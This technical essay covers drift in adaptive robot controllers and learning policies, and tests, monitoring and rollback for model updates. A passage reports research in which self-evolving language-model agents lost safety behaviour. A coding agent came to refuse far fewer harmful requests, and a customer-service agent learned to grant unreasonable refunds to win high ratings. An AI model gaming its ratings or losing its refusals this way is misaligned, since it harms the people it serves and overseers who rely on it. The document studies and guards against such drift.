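With η = 0.1, the estimate shrinks by 0.1% per step and halves in about 690 steps, although the motor hasn't changed. The robot keeps sending a command and the arm doesn't move. A weak motor and a dragging cable would explain this equally well, and the data can't distinguish them because the command never varies.

The usual measurements don't reveal the drift, because they improve as it happens. The arm rests 0.1θ̂ cm from its target, so as the estimate θ̂ drifts from 1 to 0.5, the position error falls from 0.1 to 0.05 cm. The prediction error also halves.

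### Bursting

Putting the command into the equation for x shows what happens next:

$$x_{t+1}=\left(1-\frac{1}{\hat\theta_t}\right)x_t+0.1$$

The factor in brackets multiplies any departure from the resting position at each step. When θ̂ is 0.6, the factor is −0.67, so a nudge makes the arm swing back and forth a few times and settle. At 0.5 the factor is −1 and the swings no longer die out. At 0.45 it is −1.22, and each swing is larger than the one before.

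The arm therefore starts to shake after a long quiet period. The shaking produces large commands and movements, which are informative, so the estimate rises again. Once the estimate is above 0.5, the shaking dies down and the drift resumes. Engineers call this bursting. A technician who tests the arm between bursts will find it steady and accurate.

A controller can prevent the drift in several ways, each of which limits what it can learn:

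- **A dead zone** skips the update while the error is small. The cable causes errors of at most 0.1, so a dead zone of 0.12 stops the drift completely. It also leaves real changes uncorrected if their errors stay below 0.12.
- **Leakage** pulls the estimate back towards a trusted value, here 1, by adding −ησ(θ̂ − 1) to each update. With σ = 0.05, the estimate settles at 0.83. If the motor really does weaken, the pull makes the estimate too high. The trusted value also matters, because a pull towards zero would speed up this drift.
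- **Projection** keeps the estimate within a permitted range. With a range of 0.7 to 1.3, the drift stops at 0.7, where the arm is still stable. The controller then can't represent a motor that has lost half its strength.

More varied commands also help. If the commands vary around their average with standard deviation s, the estimate settles near s²/(s² + 0.01), which is 0.9 when s is 0.3 but only 0.5 when s is 0.1, the same size as the disturbance. Deliberately shaking the arm would add this variation, but if the arm is holding a tray of hot tea, it is better to stop learning until the tray is down.

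The research aircraft X-15-3, which had an adaptive controller, went out of control on 15 November 1967 at 230,000 feet and near five times the speed of sound, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, a paper in NASA's technical archive, describes the aircraft as the only X-15 with advanced pilot displays and an adaptive flight control system, so comparing it with the others can't separate the effect of the displays from that of the controller. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the circumstances behind the aircraft's anomalous behaviour in a simulation that included a detailed model of the adaptive controller. This makes the controller a credible contributor to the accident, but doesn't establish that it was the only cause or that its parameters drifted as the arm's estimate does.

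### Ending below the unadapted model

Machine learning's best long-run evidence on drift comes from image recognition. Many methods of test-time adaptation lower the entropy of the network's predictions:

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$$

Here p is the probability the network gives to each class c. Entropy is high when the network spreads its probability over many classes and zero when it puts all of it on one. Lowering entropy makes the network more confident, which helps if its most probable class is usually correct. But a network that assigns every image to the same class with complete confidence also has zero entropy, so a network can minimise this proxy perfectly and still be useless for the task.

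Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, tested whether adaptation stays useful over a long run. They built sequences of 7.5 million images in which one kind of corruption, such as blur, gradually gives way to another. They kept the difficulty constant within each sequence so that any drop in accuracy would come from the learner, not from harder images. They define collapse as accuracy falling below that of the same network without adaptation.

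| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Tent, which lowers entropy | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA, which restores 0.1% of the weights at every step | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA, which lowers entropy but skips unsuitable images | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA, which adds a penalty for leaving the original weights | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb, which uses ETA's loss and resets every 1,000 steps | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

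ETA, EATA and RDumb use much the same loss, so comparing them shows how much protection against drift matters. At medium difficulty, ETA's accuracy ends near zero. EATA adds a penalty that works like leakage and reaches 35.4%. RDumb restores the original network after every 64,000 images and does slightly better.

ETA had looked safe on an older test sequence a tenth as long, where it scored 43.8% against 18.0% for the unadapted network. EATA's protection also depended on the network. With a vision transformer, a different type of image network, EATA scored 38.5% at medium difficulty. The unadapted transformer scored 42.0%, and RDumb scored 50.2%. A short trial with one network is therefore weak evidence that a method will remain stable.

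### What has changed since 2023

Newer methods score higher, but some still collapse. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, reran many methods in one software package. REM, a method from 2025, raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 54.9% to 66.2% on the easy sequences and from 41.7% to 58.0% on the medium ones, but lowered it from 14.8% to 11.0% on the hard ones. In the same study, EATA with the standard network reached 0.8% on the hard sequences, below the 1.3% the network scored without adaptation. Press and colleagues had measured 8.7% for EATA, so details of the set-up can evidently decide whether a method collapses.

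A fixed reset schedule also has costs, because it can throw away useful learning or come too late. Lim and colleagues instead reset when the network's predictions become unusually concentrated. For each batch of images, they average the network's outputs, convert the average into probabilities and compute

$$C=\sum_c p_c\log p_c$$

C is −0.69 when predictions split evenly between two classes and −0.06 when they split 99 to 1. When C rises above its running average, the software resets the layers nearest the output, and it resets more layers the further C has risen. These resets were added to ROID, a 2024 method that already mixes the original weights back in. On the hard sequences, accuracy was 12.5% with ROID alone, 15.4% with fixed resets and 22.2% with adaptive resets. On the medium sequences, fixed resets slightly lowered accuracy, while adaptive ones raised it by about two points. *RDumb++*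 (Mishra, 2026) also uses the predictions to trigger resets and reports gains of 2 to 3 points over RDumb at medium difficulty.

Researchers still dispute whether anything works better than resetting. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) reports that its method, PeTTA, beat resetting on every dataset, even when the resets came exactly at each change of conditions. But in Lim and colleagues' tests, PeTTA reached 22.6% on the medium sequences, against 39.4% for ETA with fixed resets.

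Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, studied another common safeguard. One copy of the network, the student, learns from the predictions of a second copy, the teacher. After each step, the teacher becomes a weighted average of itself and the student:

$$\theta^{\text{teacher}}_{n}=\beta\,\theta^{\text{teacher}}_{n-1}+(1-\beta)\,\theta^{\text{student}}_{n}$$

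The teacher is not a stable reference, even though it changes slowly with the usual β of 0.999. After n steps, the original network's weight in the average is βⁿ, or 37% after 1,000 steps and less than 1% after 5,000. By then, the teacher consists almost entirely of past students, and it passes their mistakes on to the next one.

Sójka and colleagues compared this teacher with one that never changes. They used a simple loss to train the student to agree with the teacher on differently altered versions of an image, and showed the network the same sequence of corrupted images either once or 20 times.

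| Teacher | One pass | 20 passes |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| Slowly changing | 27.3% | 7.9% |
| Frozen | 28.8% | 31.3% |

In 21 of 40 long tests across four published methods, the original version ended at least one point below the unadapted network. With a frozen teacher, this happened in three tests. But freezing the teacher can prevent useful learning. In one long test, CoTTA reached 52.8% with its original teacher and 35.4% with a frozen one.

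These results apply only partly to robots. A robot's mistakes, unlike an image classifier's, affect what it sees next. If it misjudges a shelf and knocks something over, it then learns from the disturbed scene. Robots also see long runs of similar images, and all the methods Sójka and colleagues tested got worse when images of the same class arrived together. Lim and colleagues' alarm would need changes because a robot arm also produces highly concentrated outputs when it is correctly holding a tray steady. Hansen and colleagues saw little harm when they ran their robot policies for ten times the normal length, but the ImageNet results suggest that this may be too short to reveal a collapse.

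### Forgetting and the loss of plasticity

A network's skills share weights, so an update that improves the grip on cups can worsen the grip on plates. If the robot handles only cups for a month, nothing corrects the damage. Coursey and colleagues measured this kind of damage in simulated robots that returned to earlier tasks.

The 2026 evidence on vision-language-action models shows little forgetting but covers only short periods of training. Hiratsuka and colleagues' model got worse on only five of 40 tasks. After Zhang, Li and colleagues updated the prompt, 114 successes became failures, but this doesn't show forgetting. If each of the 800 episodes had the same 63.5% chance of success, running an unchanged policy twice would produce about 185 such reversals by chance. Neither experiment tested what happens to a skill that the robot hasn't practised for months.

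Loss of plasticity means that a network can no longer learn well, even if its old skills are intact. Many networks contain units that output max(0, wx + b). Suppose x always lies between 0 and 1, w is 2 and b is −0.5. The unit is active whenever x is above 0.25. If one bad update moves b to −2.5, the output is zero for every possible x. The gradient is then also zero, so ordinary training can't revive the unit. A network with many dead units may still perform familiar tasks but fail to adapt to a new lamp.

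Sójka and colleagues found a related symptom in collapsed image networks, a severe drop in the effective rank of their features (roughly the number of independent ways the features vary). The rank stayed high when the teacher was frozen.

A developer can test plasticity directly by training a copy of the current policy on a small, fixed task and counting the training steps it needs to reach a set standard. If the reference policy needs 200 steps and the current one needs 600, the network is losing its ability to learn, regardless of its success rate in the kitchen.

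### Losing caution while gaining skill

A robot practises its useful skills every day, but it may need to act cautiously only a few times a year. Ordinary training can therefore erode safe behaviour while the task success rate rises.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, looked for this effect in self-evolving agents, which are language-model-based programs that change their own model, memory, tools or working procedure. They call harmful changes of this kind "misevolution".

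In one experiment, models that trained themselves on tasks they had generated all scored lower on safety tests afterwards. Shao and colleagues tested two of the models every ten steps during 200 steps of training and found that safety declined gradually. The training data contained no explicitly harmful material, so filtering out dangerous examples wouldn't have prevented the decline. For one model, extra safety training afterwards raised the share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

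In another experiment, the model's parameters stayed fixed while a coding agent worked through a set of programming problems three times and stored the strategies it had used. With those strategies added to its input, the agent refused 54.4% of harmful coding requests, down from 99.4%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules brought refusals back up to 66.9%. An operator who freezes a robot's parameters but lets it build up a memory should therefore repeat the safety tests as the memory grows.

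The decline can also be sudden. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent's behaviour remained stable for more than 50 rounds, then became unsafe by round 60. In between, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and then began to associate refunds with good ratings. Testing on a fixed schedule could miss such a change for some time, so an operator should also test after unusual events.

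The percentages don't carry over to robots. The coding agent began with safety training that made it refuse almost every harmful request, while many robot policies start with much less safe behaviour that could erode. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) notes that robots are mostly trained to copy demonstrations in which safety is only implicit. The agents also learned from task feedback or ratings, which a robot without a reward signal doesn't have. A force limit on a separate controller can't erode in this way.

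The same mechanism probably applies to robots that receive no reward, since forgetting doesn't require one. Suppose a robot learned from demonstrations to pause when a child reaches across the table. If it then works for six months in a home without children, its new recordings will contain nothing that preserves this behaviour.

### A reference that stays fixed

Li and colleagues use the term "safety drift" for updates that change previously safe behaviour, sometimes invisibly until something fails. Software engineers normally guard against this with regression testing, rerunning old tests after every change. Li and colleagues consider exhaustive regression testing impractical for a vision-language-action model, because there are too many possible combinations of images, instructions and people, and the outputs vary from run to run. They call for smaller test suites that efficiently show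 how behaviour has changed. They don't report how often safety drift occurs, so an operator has to measure it on the actual robot.

The comparison has to use the reference policy, not the previous version. Suppose each nightly update may lose 1% of the performance of the version before it. After 30 updates, the remaining share is

$$0.99^{30}\approx 0.74$$

Each step looked harmless, but the robot has lost about a quarter of its original performance. Comparing consecutive versions also requires far more testing. The table assumes the reference succeeds in 90% of attempts. The last column gives the number of trials each version needs for an 80% chance of detecting the loss, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

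| Updates since the reference | Share of performance left | Success rate | Trials per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 89.1% | about 14,300 |
| 5 | 95.1% | 85.6% | about 680 |
| 10 | 90.4% | 81.4% | about 200 |
| 30 | 74.0% | 66.6% | about 35 |

Running 14,300 trials every night is impractical, so a nightly comparison with the previous version could miss the loss every time. A monthly comparison with the reference would reveal it after an afternoon or two of trials.

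The developer should run the reference policy again for each comparison instead of relying on its old scores. If the gripper's rubber has worn down since the first tests, the reference and the updated policy will both do worse, and only a fresh run of the reference can show that the updates didn't cause the drop.

### What to measure

**Fixed test tasks** give the most direct evidence. The original and adapted policies should attempt the same tasks from the same starting positions, and some tasks should test rare but important skills, such as pausing for a hand. Besides the average success rate, the developer should report what Sójka and colleagues call the negative flip rate, the share of all cases that the original policy got right and the adapted one gets wrong. If 10% of cases change from success to failure and another 10% from failure to success, the average stays the same but the negative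 flip rate is 10%.

The flip rate can give an early warning. On the long tests, CoTTA's flip rate kept rising even where its average accuracy was excellent, while the rate with a frozen teacher stayed level. Some flips happen by chance, so the developer should also measure the flip rate between two runs of the reference. If that rate is 8%, a rate of 9% for the updated policy is little evidence of drift.

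**Action differences on stored scenes** need no robot time. The software feeds the same recorded images, sensor readings and instructions to both policies and compares their commands:

$$D_i=\lVert \pi_{\text{new}}(o_i)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_i)\rVert$$

The average of D can hide large changes in a few scenes. If the commanded hand positions differ by 0.1 cm in 990 scenes and by 30 cm in ten, the average difference is only 0.4 cm. A person should look at the scenes with the largest differences, and the developer should report results separately for scenes with people, heat or sharp objects. Some large differences may be improvements, such as a better grip. Even if every difference is small, the new policy may still be unsafe, because it may lead the robot into situations that the stored scenes don't include.

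**Near-miss and intervention rates** measure the robot's behaviour during its actual work. A near miss should be defined using a sensor that learning can't alter, for example as moving faster than 0.5 m/s within 30 cm of a person. The safety layer's log also shows what share of proposed commands the layer had to change. If that share rises, the policy is relying more on the layer, even if no accident has happened. The operator should divide the counts of near misses and interventions by the number of tasks or hours, because a week with house guests will produce more near misses. Intervention rates can also fall without any improvement in the robot, because an owner who has got used to its clumsiness may stop correcting it.

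**Alarms on trends** can detect a slow rise that never crosses a weekly limit. One simple method keeps a running total of the excess over a chosen level k:

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+n_t-k)$$

Suppose a robot usually needs four interventions per 1,000 tasks, the operator sets k to 5, and the alarm goes off when S exceeds 6. Over eight weeks with 4, 5, 4, 6, 6, 7, 6 and 7 interventions per 1,000 tasks, S goes 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7, so the alarm goes off in the eighth week. A rule that required ten interventions in one week would not have set it off. But S takes too long to build up after a sudden change like the refund agent's, so a single serious event should also trigger the fixed tests at once.

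An alarm shows that something has changed but not why. Combining the measurements narrows down the cause.

| What the measurements show | Likely cause | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| The reference policy has got worse too | The hardware or the surroundings changed | Joints, camera, gripper and recent changes in the room |
| The proxy loss fell while the test tasks got worse | The proxy no longer matches the task | Whether one prediction error could have two causes |
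| Parameters moved during long periods of similar commands | The data were uninformative | Whether learning should pause when the robot holds still |
| Recent tasks are fine but unpractised ones got worse | Forgetting | Which old recordings the training data left out |
| Old tasks are fine but the fixed learning exercise takes longer | Loss of plasticity | The number of dead units and the effective rank |
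| Success is steady but the robot uses fewer methods | Feedback from its own recordings | The mix of grips, routes and speeds over time |

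## Testing, accepting and undoing an update

Measuring drift reveals a bad change only after the robot has been acting on it. An operator can stop many bad changes earlier by training a candidate update on a copy of the policy and giving that copy control in stages. Suppose a home robot now sets cups down too hard because its wrist has stiffened. An update meant to correct this could go through the following stages.

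| Stage | Who or what decides | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Software, under a rule the developer set | A jump in prediction error, a measurement of wear, or a date |
| Candidate copy | The training software | Whether the proxy loss has levelled off |
| Offline tests | The developer, by a rule fixed beforehand | Success, safety costs and lost skills, compared with the reference policy |
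| Trial without control | Software can reject the candidate, and a person lets it proceed | Commands the candidate would have sent, and its prediction errors |
| Limited use | A person nearby can stop the robot, and the developer decides whether to extend the trial | Near misses, interventions and finished tasks |
| Full use | The operator | The same counts over a longer period |
| Rollback | Software, at a preset limit, or anyone in the room | One serious event or a sustained decline |

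In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) found no earlier work that had combined versioning, an acceptance test and rollback for retrained robot skills and measured the overhead on one system. The evidence for each stage therefore comes mostly from separate experiments.

### Starting and stopping

Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, use a world model to decide when an update should start. Their method builds on DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that learns a world model from the robot's experience and trains the policy mostly on outcomes the model imagines. While the robot works, the model keeps predicting the next 15 steps. For each sensor reading x, the software later computes the average error

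$$e_t=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{15}\left|\hat x_{t+i}-x_{t+i}\right|$$

and then averages over all the readings. It computes a second error for the predicted reward. Both stay roughly level as long as nothing changes. The software tracks their running means and standard deviations, and starts fine-tuning when either error is more than three standard deviations from its mean.

During fine-tuning, the robot keeps working and the software retrains the world model and the policy on the new experience. It leaves out recordings from before the change, because the robot or its surroundings may behave differently now. Fine-tuning ends when the reward, the two prediction errors and three internal measures have all settled:

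- The dynamics loss measures how well the world model predicts the next state.
- The advantage magnitude measures how much better the chosen actions are than expected, so a high value means the policy is still finding improvements.
- The value loss measures the error in forecasts of long-term reward.

No single measure is enough to show that learning has finished. The policy may appear finished while the world model is still inaccurate, or the world model may stabilize just before the policy produces new behavior.

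| Robot | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-legged walker, ten runs | Half the gear ratio in a random joint | Walking again within 10,000 steps (two simulated minutes), with slightly less reward than before |
| Simulated ANYmal, a four-legged robot, nine runs | A third of the normal speed in one hind leg's three motors | A stable gait after about four minutes on average, but another run never settled and the software gave up |
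| Real model car at one-tenth scale | Move from simulation to a real track | Steadier driving after eight minutes, and rewards close to those in simulation after about half an hour |
| The same car | Socks on the rear wheels | A 20% drop in reward, after which the car learned to drive slightly slower |

These results show that prediction errors can reveal sudden damage and that internal measures can help a robot decide when to stop learning. But the method uses a task reward at every stage. The trigger includes the reward error, the policy learns from rewards during fine-tuning, and the stopping rule uses the reward, the advantage and the value loss. Without a reward, only the sensor-prediction error and the dynamics loss would remain.

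In the socks example, the averaged sensor error barely rose, although the error for the car's turning speed spiked, because averaging over all the readings hid the spike. A robot without a reward signal could have missed the change unless its software checked each reading separately. A running mean can also hide slow wear. If a wrist stiffens over six months, the mean rises along with the error, and the error may never cross the limit. Comparing the current error with errors recorded at the last full test would avoid this.

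Domberg and Schildbach update the policy that is controlling the robot, with no separate acceptance test. They warn that a reinforcement learning agent has to make a mistake several times before it learns to avoid it. They suggest that an inspection robot with a damaged joint adapt only enough to reach a safe place and wait for a mechanic.

A trigger can also fire when nothing is wrong. *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (2026) starts updates only when a detector reports a disruption. With normal camera images, the software still updated 12.7% of the times the robot planned its next actions. With corrupted images, the rate was 59.3%. Without the detector, it was about 98% for both normal and corrupted images. The detector mainly saves computation, so the robot still needs a way to check whether an update is good.

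### VANE's shadow copy

*VANE* (Ji, Xia and colleagues, 2026) waits until later observations support each update before using it to control the robot. Like TTT-VLA, VANE freezes a vision-language-action model and adapts only latent prompts. It stores eight prompts, and a small frozen network mixes the two that best suit the current image and instruction, so different tasks can use different corrections.

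VANE's proxy objective is to predict what the camera will see eight steps later. A frozen video network converts the later image into features, and the prediction loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual features. An update proceeds as follows:

1. The robot works with its old prompts while the software tracks the policy's attention, meaning how heavily it weighs each part of the image. In the example Ji and colleagues show, attention shifts sharply when the gripper touches, closes on or lifts an object.
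2. When attention shifts, the software copies the prompts and takes one small gradient step on this shadow copy. The step lowers a focused loss, which counts only the 32 image patches that received the most attention.
3. The old prompts keep control. Over the next four comparisons, the software computes the prediction losses of both versions on the same images, with the same random noise.
4. The software commits the copy if it passes the test below. Otherwise it deletes the copy, as it also does if the episode ends before the fourth comparison.

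For each loss, let R be the relative improvement:

$$R=\frac{L_{\text{old}}-L_{\text{candidate}}}{L_{\text{old}}}$$

The candidate has to meet three conditions. R must be above zero for the average focused loss, R must not be negative for the average loss over the whole image, and the focused loss must be lower in more than half of the comparisons, or at least three of four. For example, if the old prompts have focused losses of 0.50, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.50 and the candidate has 0.48, 0.39, 0.63 and 0.47, the average falls by 1.5% and the loss is lower in three of the four comparisons. The software then commits the candidate unless the average loss over the whole image has risen.

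The candidate must not steer the robot during this test because its actions would affect the images used to judge it. A prompt that made the arm stop moving could pass because the images would be nearly identical and so easy to predict. With the old prompts in control, the test scores both versions on the same images, so a difference in loss can come only from the prompts.

### What VANE improved

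Ji and colleagues decided to use several prompts after testing a simpler system, with one prompt and TTT-VLA's proxy, on four tasks for a simulated WidowX arm. The system succeeded 64.1% of the time without adaptation. Adapting one shared prompt to all four tasks lowered this to 63.3%, while adapting a separate prompt for each task raised it to 66.1%. The shared prompt lowered success on the spoon task by 5.7 points, so corrections that suited some tasks evidently interfered with others.

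The table compares average success rates with no adaptation, immediate updates and validated updates on four WidowX tasks and four tasks for a simulated Google Robot.

| Proxy and prompts | WidowX: none | Immediate | Validated | Google Robot: none | Immediate | Validated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot state, one prompt | 64.3% | 64.7% | 65.9% | 73.6% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| Robot state, eight prompts | 67.5% | 67.8% | 68.8% | 72.3% | 71.6% | 71.7% |
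| Future image, one prompt | 67.5% | 67.5% | 69.0% | 64.2% | 64.7% | 65.3% |
| Future image, eight prompts (full VANE) | 70.7% | 70.3% | 71.2% | 70.1% | 70.5% | 70.4% |

On WidowX, full VANE reached 71.2%, 3.2 points above a test-time training baseline that adapted one prompt on stored images and then kept it fixed. Full VANE reached 70.7% without adapting, so learning during deployment added only half a point. Most of the 3.2-point difference came from how Ji and colleagues had trained the policy beforehand.

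Another experiment isolates the validation step, using future-image prediction with one prompt. Updating immediately gave a success rate of 67.5%, the same as no adaptation. Updating only when attention shifted, but accepting every candidate, gave 67.3%. Adding validation raised the rate to 69.0%, with the software accepting 19.4% of the candidates. The gain is small, but it supports testing updates before use rather than only making fewer of them.

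The Google Robot results are mixed. On three tasks, full VANE scored 72.4%, below the baseline's 73.6%. With a fourth task, putting an object in a drawer, VANE scored 70.4% and the baseline 64.6%. That lead came entirely from the drawer task, where the baseline succeeded only 19.0% of the time in one of the two test settings. Validation did about as well as immediate updating, and the simpler system with one prompt had the best overall score. All of these tests were in simulation.

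VANE checks an update's predictions but doesn't measure task success or safety. An update could help the model predict how tea will spill without making the arm carry it more carefully. The software gives both versions the same placeholder in place of an action and scores only their predictions, so the actions the candidate would choose go untested until it controls the robot.

Four comparisons also provide little evidence. If each were a coin toss, a candidate no better than the old prompts would win at least three of them 31% of the time, though the other two conditions would block some of these candidates. VANE's test is a sensible filter for small corrections to a robot that handles sponges, but a robot that carries hot tea also needs a test of its behaviour.

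### High-confidence policy improvement

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, propose a stricter rule based on performance. The user chooses a minimum performance ρ₋ and an acceptable probability of error δ. The algorithm must then satisfy

$$\Pr\big(\text{it returns a policy } \pi \text{ with } \rho(\pi)<\rho_-\big)\le\delta$$

where ρ(π) is the average return of policy π. A user who sets ρ₋ to the current policy's performance and δ to 5% accepts at most a 5% chance that the algorithm returns a worse policy. If no candidate passes, the algorithm reports that it found no solution and the old policy stays in place.

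The algorithm uses a fifth of the recorded runs to choose a candidate policy and saves the rest for a single test. If it chose among hundreds of policies and tested the best one on the same runs, that policy might score well only by chance.

The candidate doesn't have to run on the robot for this test. For each recorded run with return R, the algorithm computes

$$\hat\rho=R\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

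The product measures how much more or less likely the candidate would have been to take the recorded actions. The average over many runs estimates the candidate's performance, and a statistical lower bound on that average must exceed ρ₋. The products vary enormously in long runs. After 100 steps, the product is about 131 if the candidate is 5% more likely to take each action, and about 0.006 if it is 5% less likely. A few runs can dominate the estimate, so the method works best for short tasks and for candidates that stay close to the old policy.

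In Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a weak car has to climb out of a valley, the strictest version of the test needed 900 recorded runs to approve an improvement, or 400 with a better way of choosing candidates. An approximate version needed as few as 50. Wrong approvals stayed below 0.6%, compared with the permitted 5%. But the guarantee assumes that the environment doesn't change, and Thomas and colleagues say it is only approximate otherwise. This is a serious limitation for a robot that learns because its home keeps changing.

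The rule also needs R, which an unscored recording doesn't contain. A developer could replace the return with VANE's prediction loss, but the guarantee would then cover only prediction.

### Using a measured safety cost

A measure of unsafe behaviour can replace the missing return. Thomas et al. (2019) describe algorithms that let users define undesirable behaviour for themselves. For a home robot, a run could score 1 if its sensors record a near miss with a person, and 0 otherwise. The software would accept a candidate only if the upper confidence limit on its near-miss rate is below the reference policy's rate.

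Suppose extensive testing has put the reference policy's near-miss rate at 4% of runs. A candidate update passes at 95% confidence if it has at most six near misses in 300 runs. A candidate no safer than the reference has about a 4% chance of passing. A candidate with a true rate of 2%, half the reference's, passes only 61% of the time, so the test rejects many good updates in order to keep out bad ones.

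A robot that never moves would pass a test that counts only near misses. Qin and colleagues made a similar mistake with a safety layer that cut violations by 98% to 100% on five simulated tasks, then found that it had discarded almost all of the arm's commands. An acceptance test must therefore also require a minimum amount of useful work. The developer can measure this in a test kitchen with a scale in the sink or a person keeping score, even if the home where the robot will work has neither.

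### Three hundred trials

A policy that fails in 1% of trials has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure, because

$$0.99^{300}\approx0.049$$

A candidate that completes 300 independent trials without failing has a failure rate below about 1%, at 95% confidence. At five minutes a trial, including scene resets, this takes 25 hours. A single robot can't test hourly updates this way, because only 12 trials fit into an hour, and 12 successes rule out only failure rates above 22%.

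The test can also reject good candidates. A policy that fails on average once in 1,000 trials has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300. Repeating the test until the candidate passes would defeat its purpose. The developer could instead decide in advance to allow one failure, but the test would then need 473 trials, or about 39 hours.

Robot studies usually run far fewer trials. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) gives 10 to 60 per setting as typical. According to *Physical AI* (2026), even if a robot succeeds in all 20 of 20 trials, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for its success rate is only 83.2%.

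Comparing two policies can take even longer. *Physical AI* calculates that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy, or 59 hours for both at five minutes a trial. Running both policies from the same starting positions reduces the number of trials needed, and *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) estimates that detecting a larger, 20-point difference takes 57 matched pairs. A sequential test lets the developer stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that such a test needs up to 70% fewer trials than standard fixed-size tests, partly because it can score progress as well as success. Stopping early doesn't help much when the aim is to show that failures are rare, because a candidate that never fails still has to complete all 300 trials.

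A fleet of 25 robots could run 300 trials of the same candidate in an hour. If each robot adapts to its own home, though, the candidates differ and the robots can't pool their trials. *Physical AI* also warns that trials may be correlated if they share a set-up or an operator. Three hundred trials in one kitchen are weaker evidence about homes in general than ten trials in each of 30 kitchens.

### Testing again and again

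Suppose the acceptance test passes a harmful update 5% of the time. If 20 harmful candidates come up over the robot's life and the test's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx64\%$$

Without independence, the guarantee is weaker still. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the original paper's claim that the total chance of error over k rounds is at most 2δ. The correct limit is kδ. With δ at 5%, this limit reaches 100% after 20 rounds. To keep the total at 5% over 20 rounds, each test would need a δ of 0.25%, and showing a failure rate below 1% would then take 597 trials, or about 50 hours.

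Researchers who study medical software call a gradual decline in performance through a series of approved updates "bio-creep". In simulations, *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) found that bio-creep occurred regularly when the approval rule didn't limit errors over the whole series. Two rules that did limit them controlled bio-creep and still approved most of the useful updates. But *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that this kind of protection assumes the data keep the same distribution over time, which a deployed robot's operator can't rely on.

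For the next table, we assume one robot runs tests around the clock, one candidate update in ten is harmful, and the test passes 5% of the harmful ones.

| Time between candidates | Five-minute trials available | Failure rates ruled out if no trial fails | Harmful updates accepted per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 12 | Above 22% | 44 |
| One day | 288 | Above 1.0% | 1.8 |
| One week | 2,016 | Above 0.15% | 0.26 |
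| 30 days | 8,640 | Above 0.03% | 0.06 |

The last column makes hourly updates look better than they are, because a candidate that fails in 2% of trials would pass a 12-trial test 78% of the time, not 5%.

### How often and how much to update

The developer should usually wait to change the policy itself until they have collected weeks of recordings and can test one candidate properly. Splitting the same change into tiny nightly updates makes each loss of performance harder to detect.

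More frequent updates are reasonable when the developer has already tested the whole range of values they can set. To correct the stiff wrist, for example, software might multiply the wrist's commands by a factor kept between 0.8 and 1.2. The developer can test 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and several values in between before release, and the robot can then adjust the factor every minute without a new 300-trial test. This doesn't work for a neural network's encoder, because nobody can list the behaviours that changing it might produce.

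Limiting how much of the network can change may also improve the result. *M²AdaptVLA* (2026) updates a policy for wiping a board, using the difference between predicted and measured forces at the wrist. Adapting the first four layers gave an average success rate of 97.5%, compared with 87.5% for adapting all 24 layers and 85.0% for the fixed policy. Each policy had only 20 trials per condition, so the gap between four and 24 layers could be due to chance. The smaller update was also faster, taking 160 milliseconds instead of 268.

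### Whether an acceptance test is worth its cost

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes two simulated systems that did better when they tested updates before accepting them. In the first, a program repeatedly revised the software around a robot's model. Accepting every revision made the robot worse within a few rounds. Keeping the old version unless the new one beat it raised success from 51% to 67%, using 100 trial runs per round. The second system, Robo-COP, reached 73.8% success when it adopted a fine-tuned policy only after verifying an improvement, compared with 65.8% when it fine-tuned on a fixed schedule.

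A simplified pushing problem gave the opposite result. A very cautious test accepted no updates, and a less cautious one accepted 31.6% of them with 2,000 episodes per round. In separate runs, accepting every update led to better learning than either test. An acceptance test therefore seems most useful when candidate updates are often harmful. If most are good, the test mainly slows learning, which may still be acceptable when one bad update could injure someone.

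Qin and colleagues measured how often their test rejected damaged and undamaged updates on simulated manipulation tasks. It rejected all 12 updates that they had deliberately damaged, although they admit that the way they set its threshold nearly guaranteed this. It also rejected 22.5% of the undamaged updates, with rates from 0% to 50% across four runs. They don't know how many of the rejected updates were better than the versions they would have replaced.

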